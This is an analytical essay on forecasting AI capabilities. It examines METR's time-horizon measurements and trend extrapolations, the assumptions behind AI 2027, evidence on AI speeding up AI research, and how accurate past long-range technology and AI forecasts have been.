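*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. METR's suite of January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to finish the tasks as quickly as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Each AI system attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail.

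METR fits a curve to these results. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) amounts to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If t equals h, p is one half.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of about 70 minutes. These two figures give a β of about 0.6. On this curve, the model would fail 1 in 50 one-minute tasks and complete 1 in 6 tasks that take a person a month. METR had no task longer than 30 hours, so no data support the estimate for month-long tasks.

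The last step is to plot the horizons of the record-setting models on a log scale against their release dates and draw a straight line through them. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements, explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long an AI system can work alone. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate used to define the horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks had clear criteria for success, and the people METR timed had no more background on them than a new employee would. Someone who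 already knows the project would often be much faster.

### From five hours to a working month

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. To get there the horizon has to double

log₂(10,020 / 320) ≈ 4.97 times.

METR fitted its line to three different periods and got three doubling times:

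| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | Time to a working month | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 980 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 650 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 440 days | February 2027 |

All three forecasts start from the same measurement but differ by almost a year and a half because of which old models they include. The error formula for extended trends does not account for this choice, since it assumes the drift was the same throughout the record.

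A forecaster can try to settle it by asking what caused the faster growth. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, takes up a sizeable part of the companies' spending on computing. This is plausible, because a company can't keep raising the share of its budget that goes to one kind of training indefinitely. If the post is right, the 89-day line describes a temporary speedup, and the older lines are better guides to 2028.

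Another way is to check which line predicted the next models. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A METR researcher forecast AI's software engineering abilities while Opus 4.5 still held the record. About a month later, the researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the forecasts already felt "much too conservative". Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. The 196-day line would have reached 12 hours in July 2026, and even the 89-day line would not have reached it until March.

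But when METR used only its private tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, a level the slow line would have reached within three months. The same change moved the horizons of most models by only 5 to 10 per cent. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of public research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR takes this as a sign of how much a few tasks can affect the result. It also means that we cannot choose between the lines on the basis of one new model.

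### Errors that matter and errors that don't

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep curves, which made every fit a little too shallow and exaggerated the horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent drop is a third of a doubling, so it delays the date when horizons reach a working month by about one month on the fastest line and two on the slowest.

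The human times are also rough. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It thinks 80 per cent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. Correcting for this noise might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR says the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found an error in the other direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the variation between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

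Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of this analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number moves the line up or down without changing its slope. Even a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or about 107 days on the fastest line. ErnestScribbler mentions that stronger professionals may have taken on the harder tasks, which could change the slope. Their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, so true progress would be faster than the line shows. Nobody outside METR has the data to test this.

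The choice of success rate matters much more. An employer might not want a worker who fails half the time. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings. METR finds that the two have grown at very similar rates, so anyone who requires 80% success must wait about 300 days longer on the fastest trend line and 660 on the slowest. At 99%, the fitted curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't report horizons at that level because measuring them properly would take many more very short tasks. A forecast that AI will do "month-long tasks" by a certain year therefore means little without a stated success rate.

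When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 89-day line passes 16 hours in April 2026. More than three of the five doublings between Opus 4.5 and a working month lie above 16 hours, so nobody could have checked most of the forecast against a reliable measurement.

METR has since tried to measure longer tasks. It published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement, which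 the update also includes. When asked to design new tests of AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Extending the trend for programming may therefore not predict when AI systems will match people's judgement.

### Where the human unit stops working

Extending the trend line assumes that every doubling of task length is an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by estimating from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this easier range between 2023 and early 2025. METR's trend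 fits starting in 2019 and 2023 include that whole period, and its fit starting in 2024 includes the later part. Some of the growth in those years therefore came from handling tasks that were longer but not much harder, and no similar range appears in the data above 30 minutes.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of extra capability, the way a degree Celsius always stands for the same difference in temperature. "Exponential progress" may therefore be a fact about the measure alone. This is a good reason not to infer the size of a future leap in intelligence from the shape of a curve. It applies less to forecasts of the measured quantity itself, such as when a system will finish month-long programming tasks, because whether they come true doesn't depend on what intelligence is.

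The problem is worse for beings more capable than people. A working life of 40 years contains about 80,000 hours, and no one person could do a longer task. The fastest line reaches that length in April 2029 and the slowest in 2033. We could count a team's combined hours instead, but a hundred people working for a year may manage some tasks that one person could not do in a century, and may get in each other's way on others. If no team could do a task in any length of time, it has no place on the scale. For example, most people could not beat the world chess champion after any amount of practice, so we can't assign a number of hours to a machine that does.

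METR already meets a mild form of this. Where nobody it hired completed a task, a researcher estimates how long the task would take.

So even an infinite horizon would not show that a system is superhuman. A machine that could do every task a competent person can do, however long the task, would have an infinite horizon but might be no cleverer than that person.

One alternative leaves human time out of the measurement. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the formula

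score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. Old and new models rarely take the same tests, but some models in between took both, and these overlaps put everything on one scale. Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale does not stop at human ability, since researchers can keep adding harder benchmarks as long as somebody can mark the answers.

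A point on the scale has no meaning by itself, however, so Ho and colleagues converted it back into METR's unit, the time horizon. Each additional unit of C multiplies the time horizon by about 40, and the best models had gained 0.55 units a year, which implies a doubling about every four months. They extrapolated to a horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They called this forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend.

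### What AI 2027 had to assume

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which a company builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. They used METR's horizons as one input, but could not forecast superintelligence from the horizons alone.

They first had to decide what horizon, at what reliability and cost, would make a system a "superhuman coder", able to do the programming in AI research better and much faster than the best engineers. They allowed for the doublings to speed up, with each taking 10 per cent less time than the last. To extend the forecast from programming to research, they estimated how long human researchers would need unaided for each further stage, then divided that by the expected speed-up from AI. They put the speed-up at about 5 times once AI could do the coding and about 25 times once it matched the best researchers.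 If people would need ten years for a stage, a 25-fold speed-up cuts that to less than five months. Nobody has data on how long people would need to invent a superintelligence, so these estimates are judgements, and the last part of the scenario depends almost entirely on them.

The best-known critic, a physicist who writes as titotal, concentrated in June 2025 on the accelerating doublings. If the first takes D days and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, then all of them together, however many there are, take

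D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = D / (1 − 0.9) = 10D.

With D at 89 days, the horizon becomes infinite after 890 days, in May 2028. The date would be the same if Opus 4.5's horizon had been one second instead of 320 minutes. The prediction is therefore not really an extrapolation from today's systems, since it hardly depends on how capable they are.

The data METR had in March 2025 gave the idea little support. METR tried a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and it fitted clearly worse than an exponential. Doubling times have since become shorter, which is consistent with either steadily accelerating growth or a single speed-up in 2024.

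AI 2027 also gives a theoretical reason. A system that could do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, and an exponential never reaches infinity, so the curve must bend upwards if such a system ever arrives. This is correct, but it doesn't indicate when the bend begins.

In February 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule and that progress on the quantitative ones was very roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, events the scenario placed in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen after about 49 months, in mid-2029. The authors deserve credit for making predictions specific enough to grade. But the grade hardly tests the part the scenario is famous for, because it covers only the opening months, when AI was not yet supposed to be doing much of the research.

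Later evidence is mixed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, AI completed tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam allowed for unclear or impossible requests in the OpenAI data. Horizons inferred from capability indices were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure, and the original AI 2027 curve was more than 100 times too high.

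Part of that gap depends on whose time is measured. An engineer who knows the code may be up to ten times faster than the people METR hired, so the same task counts as shorter when the engineer is timed. A constant gap would also matter less than it seems, since a factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 15 months on the fastest trend line. Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October 2026. That could be because people tend to hand over harder work once a system improves. Still, a horizon measured on actual research is better evidence about whether AI can take over research than one measured on self-contained tests.

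### AI that speeds up AI research

Most forecasts of rapid progress beyond human level include a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat this loop as one of four routes to superintelligence, which they describe as more capable than large organisations of people. They first estimate progress without the loop. Computing per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Multiplying these gives about 11, which they round down to tenfold growth in effective computing every year.

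Feedback changes the form of the curve. Let A stand for the capability of the AI systems, and suppose that better systems speed up their own improvement:

dA/dt = r × A^(1 + ε).

If ε is zero, there is no feedback and A grows exponentially at the rate r. If ε is positive, each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before, and A becomes infinite at a finite date. The accelerating doublings in AI 2027 correspond to an ε of about 0.15. If ε is 1, A follows the curve that von Foerster fitted to world population.

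Genewein and colleagues do not expect growth to become infinite. They write that in finite systems, frictions usually slow growth long before that point, so the whole curve is S-shaped. Nobody knows when that would happen here, because the automation of AI research has only just begun. They add that with growth of this kind, uncertainty widens so fast that a median forecast may be of little use for decisions. They say only that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out". That is a weak claim, but I do not see how the present evidence could support a stronger one.

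Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the forecasting methods in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. They say the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. They also found that influential models of such gains lack independent validation and that the field has few resolved forecasts to learn from. They suggest that planners stop assuming long timelines if AI comes to automate more than half of AI research or can complete software projects of several weeks by itself. The second condition is close to the working month, as METR measures task length.

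### Whether the loop sustains itself

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR's staff examined company data and interviewed researchers between August and October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI use accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

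thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads this as several months ahead of the AI 2027 schedule and thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, less than a year away. That the same scenario can look months ahead on research speed and a hundredfold too high on task length shows how much the verdict depends on the measure.

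There are several reasons to be careful with the doubled pace. METR notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train on them. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the gain.

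Outsiders cannot weigh these explanations properly and have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued, perhaps rightly, that the details could help other developers go faster.

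The findings METR could publish describe AI research that still depends on people. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish summarised the report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), however, finds it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, while agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

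The staff's own estimates were far higher than METR's. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these informal polls very little weight. But even if they were accurate, they would be compatible with a company that moves only twice as fast. Suppose that AI speeds up a share s of the work 12-fold and leaves the rest alone. The overall speed-up is

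1 / (1 − s + s/12),

which equals 2 when s is about 0.55. If AI then did that 55 per cent of the work instantly, the company would still move only 2.2 times as fast as it would without AI. Further acceleration would have to come from AI taking over the other 45 per cent, which probably includes choosing what to work on, the kind of judgement on which the models did badly in METR's November tests.

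A doubled pace also doesn't show whether the loop can sustain itself. Each improvement makes research faster, but the next one may be harder to find. If each improvement speeds up research 1.3 times but the next requires 1.5 times as much work, the next takes 15 per cent longer to arrive, and progress slows unless people add more researchers or computers. If the two numbers are reversed, each improvement takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and it is not confident in the result. To tell which case holds, someone would need to keep the number of researchers and the supply of computing fixed and see whether the pace still rises, and no leading AI company has kept either fixed.

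## Checking the methods against past forecasts

It is too early to grade most forecasts about superhuman AI, but researchers have graded several large collections of older technology forecasts. For forecasts more than ten years ahead, the reported share that came true ranges from 14 to 76 per cent. Much of that gap comes from differences in how the researchers graded.

### How to grade a forecast

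*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) reviewed the evidence on that question for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. One of the clearer forecasts it quotes, from 1972, predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level in 2000 was about 370, so a strict judge would mark the forecast wrong. A judge who allows a timing error of 30 per cent of the forecast's length would accept any year from 1992 to 2008, and would mark it right because the level reached 380 in about 2005. A third judge might give 80 per cent of a mark, because by 2000 the level had risen by about that share of the predicted amount. All three rules are defensible, so graders should choose one before they look at the outcomes.

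Most old forecasts are harder to grade because their wording is vague. In 1964 a panel predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, found that the same panel expected soldiers to have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the American army had introduced the bazooka in 1942. Her team assumed it had misunderstood the forecast.

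Forecasters also rarely say how confident they are. Someone who is right half the time was well calibrated if they claimed 50 per cent confidence, but overconfident if they claimed 90 per cent.

A high score means little without a baseline, a simple method that answers the same questions. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) mentions a 1981 exercise in which forecasters judged whether each of 18 developments in mental health care would occur within thirty years. They got 13 right, or 72 per cent. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably had some skill. But simply extending the trends of 1981 might have worked as well, and nobody recorded what that method would have predicted.

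Finally, people remember the forecasts that came true. Suppose a thousand writers each make three bold predictions, and each prediction has a one in ten chance of coming true. On average, one writer will get all three right by luck, and that writer's books will stay in print. In 2014 many newspapers praised Isaac Asimov's 1964 essay about life fifty years later without counting how many of his predictions were right and how many were wrong. Asimov had written that robots would exist in 2014 but would be neither common nor very good. Robots already existed when he wrote this, and a General Motors factory had been using one since 1961. He also wrongly expected underground houses to be fairly common.

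### Four large collections

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright graded a list of 100 predicted innovations from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasts made by different methods. Mullins, who had worked on that study, then did a larger one for Open Philanthropy that also covered population, the economy and the environment. Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020.

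| Study | Forecasts graded | Horizon | Counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 years | Judges rated it a good prediction that had come true | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 on technology | Up to 10 years; 11 years or more | It happened within 30% of the horizon either side of the predicted date | 38–39%; 14% |
| Mullins | 435 from 16 documents | 10 years or more | The same rule, or within the range the forecaster gave | 35% |
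| Kott and Perconti | 81 on ground warfare | 20–30 years | A working version existed somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Albright's eight judges marked each innovation from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and he counted it as right if the average was 2 or lower. An innovation with seven 2s and one 3 ("Not Yet") would average 2.125 and fail. The judges gave good marks to the forecasts of business computers and of satellites broadcasting directly to homes, and their worst marks to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

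Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of every item on the list, and that they would probably agree about 90 to 95 per cent of them. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, infers that these items should have had a probability above 83 per cent, because the book gives a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations odds between one to five and five to one (17 to 83 per cent). If so, at least 83 of the 100 items on the main list should have come true, but only about 45 did. On the most lenient reading Muehlhauser considers, a great likelihood could be as low as 65 per cent, which would still imply about 60 successes. Kahn and Wiener were very probably overconfident, however strict the judges were.

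Kott and Perconti graded more generously than Fye and colleagues, who would have failed a technology that arrived far too early. They passed anything that existed by 2020, even if only one army was trying it out, because an army may not buy a weapon until it expects a war. They also removed forecasts too vague to assess, and did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed. In one case they included opposite predictions. A 1991 novel put an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while a later book said that no such gun would be available on the ground or in the air. The pair was likely to score one out of two whatever happened. But Kott and Perconti also deleted the forecasters' caveats and graded in 2018, two years early, and both choices could have lowered the score.

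Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply beyond ten years, but Mullins did not. In her sample, 34 per cent of ten-year forecasts succeeded, 33 per cent of those for 11 to 20 years, and 36 per cent of longer ones. The 30 per cent rule may explain part of the difference. It allows an error of three years either way on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one, so a constant success rate means that the typical error in years grows with the horizon. Mullins's team could verify only 435 of the 761 forecasts they thought gradable, and the other 326 may have differed.

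Forecasts about computing and information did better than others in three of these studies. In Albright's study they were about 80 per cent right, compared with less than about 50 per cent for forecasts in all other fields. Kott and Perconti found 87 per cent accuracy for sensors, communications and command systems, and 65 per cent for vehicles, weapons and armour. Fye and colleagues saw a similar advantage for computers and robots but could not explain it. Albright's explanation was that computers and communications were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so people could extend the trends.

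That fits what happened, but nobody in 1967 could have known which trends would last. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) looked back at the Hudson Institute's work and argued that anyone who extended the 1966 trends in transport, new materials and medicines would have expected far more change than came. Electronics was the one large field in which they would have expected too little. Albright's judges could not have detected that underestimate, because a forecast that businesses would use computers everywhere counts as correct no matter how far reality exceeds it.

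### Trends against expert opinion

Mullins sorted her forecasts by method. The last column of this table gives the average error in the predicted date, only for events that happened.

| Method | Forecasts | Share right | Average error in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 6.7 years |
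| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 10.1 years |

Extrapolation scored clearly better than the experts, but nearly all the expert forecasts come from the RAND Corporation's vague 1964 report, the one with the rocket weapon, and we can't tell from one report whether experts in general are bad forecasters or only this panel was. The forecasts from quantitative trends come from three documents, whose accuracy varies as much as the accuracy of the methods does. A NASA study of space technology was right 68 per cent of the time, a United Nations study of cities 43 per cent, and another of agriculture 20 per cent, though that one supplied only ten forecasts.

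Mullins compared each method with a random guess, which she calculated would succeed 21 per cent of the time. She assumed that the event would happen within a 59-year period, with every year equally likely. A twenty-year forecast has a window of about 12 years, or about a fifth of that period. Muehlhauser did not find this baseline convincing. It treats every event as certain to happen, so it tests only the date. Also, many of the forecasts were about quantities such as population, where copying last decade's growth rate would easily beat a random guess.

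Mullins did not show that expert opinion did better than guessing, although she concluded that all the methods did. After she removed some outliers, the success rate for expert opinion was 17 per cent, below the 21 per cent expected from guessing. Her test showed only that this shortfall could be due to chance.

In Mullins's data, excluding outliers, 52 of the 78 forecasts from quantitative trends had come true regardless of date, compared with 19 of the 58 expert forecasts. These results do not support Fye and colleagues' conclusion that experts are best at predicting *if* something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting *when*. They therefore do not support relying on experts to forecast whether superintelligence will come and on trend lines to forecast when.

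A fairer test is to give both methods the same questions, as Jing Meng and three colleagues did in 2021 for the costs of six energy technologies. They compared ranges that experts had given in earlier years for costs in or around 2019 with the ranges simple trend models would have produced from the data available at the time. The models' ranges contained the real cost much more often, and their central estimates were closer. For almost every technology, both methods underestimated how far costs would fall. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts had already shown that such models can estimate their own errors fairly well, and this comparison suggests that experts are worse at estimating theirs, at least for costs.

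When forecasters have no series of numbers to extend, whom they ask matters less than one might expect. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were in the process of coming true. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular subject did not help. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

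Better evidence on experts may come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has collected forecasts of world politics since the 1980s. The forecasters gave probabilities for questions whose answers anyone could check, some of them 25 years ahead. Tetlock and his colleagues reported in 2023 that specialists had beaten other forecasters at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but had no advantage at predicting which borders would move.

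### Disagreement about famous futurists

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used long-range forecasts of AI in his work and wanted to know whether people who make such predictions are any good at it. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by three science-fiction writers, Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, on his blog Cold Takes, he explains that he chose them because they had thought hard about technology and were clearly not famous just for having been right. He says Arb took about eight weeks to find and score hundreds of predictions in their non-fiction, and offered readers $5 for every entry they got corrected. A little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's gradable predictions had come true, and well under half of Heinlein's.

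Karnofsky thought this was fine, since many of the predictions were ambitious. The programmer Dan Luu came to the opposite view after going through Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and grading those whose predictions were old enough to check. Most scored 10 per cent or less. According to a forum post about his essay, *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he saw this as evidence against the long-range predictions behind current efforts to help the far future.

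The two samples hardly overlap, which explains part of the disagreement. Luu also graded more harshly, and thought that Arb had given credit for predictions that were trivial or had not really come true. Neither had a baseline for how many of these predictions a sensible contemporary would have got right. More usefully, Luu found that the futurists with the worst records tended to apply one big idea, such as the importance of Moore's law, to subjects they knew only slightly, while the few people who did well knew their subject in detail. This is evidence against using one trend to forecast everything, but much weaker evidence against extending the trend itself.

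Graders have given Ray Kurzweil's predictions very different scores. In a 1999 book he made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and found 86 per cent entirely or essentially correct. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade the same set, and they judged roughly two in five to be true or weakly true. A larger group of volunteers graded the 2019 predictions and judged about a quarter to be true or weakly true and about half plainly false. Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 per cent.

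Some of the predictions are easy to grade. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it to a computer, but nearly everyone was still typing. The volunteers' grades deserve more trust than Kurzweil's own because the volunteers had no reputation at stake. Their grades suggest that his predictions for twenty years ahead were less accurate than those for ten, although computing power kept growing much as he had expected.

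A forecaster can make self-grading more credible by keeping the original text unchanged. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel on 1 January 2018, the last for 2050 (*Predictions Scorecard*, 2019). He reviews them every year without changing the originals, even to correct typing errors. He still grades himself, but readers can compare each verdict with the original words.

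### Dates for thinking machines

The forecasts closest to the subject have the worst record. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, and the definition is demanding enough to leave no doubt about that. Good's wording puts the probability above 50 per cent but doesn't specify how far above. If he meant 51 per cent, he was not badly wrong. His more famous claim, that such a machine would cause an "intelligence explosion", was conditional on someone building it, so the failed date does not test it.

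In the same year Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made a less careful forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

AI researchers as a group have not always promised success within their careers. In the early 1970s Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists about when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces the answers. It labels the figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they may be numbers of people. Either way, about three in ten of the answers were twenty years or less, and the largest group, about four in ten, said more than fifty years. That group has been right so far. At a conference in 2006, 41 per cent of those who voted thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate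 every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent thought they never would.

In their 2012 paper "How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To", Armstrong and Kaj Sotala searched 257 statements about AI and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the forecast. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. Predictions whose dates had passed also looked much like those still open, so the open ones showed no sign that they would do better.

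This is good evidence that the forecasters had no reliable method, but weaker evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. If fifty people forecast a machine before 2000 and nobody builds it by then, all fifty are wrong because of a single fact, and a reader who counts fifty separate failures will become too sceptical. A forecast of "in twenty years" may also eventually be right, even if the same forecast has failed many times before.

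One proposed explanation for the dates is that people tend to predict that a technology they hope for will arrive at the latest date still within their own lifetime. In 1993 Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would upload their minds into computers. According to Brooks, who also worked there, the dates they gave fell close to their own seventieth birthdays, when uploading could still save them from dying. The writer Kevin Kelly later stated this pattern as the Maes–Garreau law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

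Armstrong and Sotala tested a version of the claim by comparing each predicted date with the forecaster's life expectancy. If the claim were true, the differences should have clustered near zero. Instead they varied widely, and many forecasters expected AI decades before their deaths while others expected it long after. The test does not fully apply to the original anecdote, because human-level AI would not necessarily save anyone's life, and Maes's colleagues were predicting something that might. But her sample was small and came from one institution, and there is a simpler explanation for what she found. Müller and Bostrom remark that forecasts of AI tend to fall about 25 years ahead regardless of when they are made, so a 45-year-old who says "in 25 years" will name the year they turn 70 without having thought about death.

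Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take a survey in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. The median reply gave a 10 per cent chance that machines able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person would exist by 2022, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. No such machine existed in 2022, but the forecast had put the chance of that at 90 per cent, so the outcome is only weak evidence that the forecast is accurate.

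They also asked which research approaches might contribute most, and those answers are already easier to check. Cognitive science came first, chosen by 48 per cent of respondents. Artificial neural networks got 40 per cent and large data sets 36 per cent, and developers built today's leading systems by combining the two. About a third chose methods "currently completely unknown". The experts had the right approach on their list but did not foresee how far ahead of the others it would be, which became clear only a few years later.

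### Experts who expected too little

Forecasts of AI have recently gone wrong in the other direction. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best score in June 2022 on MATH, a collection of problems from school competitions. The best model at the time scored about 7 per cent. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent, and the actual score was 50.3 per cent.

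The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 80 experts on AI and other risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of forecasting events a few months or years ahead. When the institute graded the AI questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

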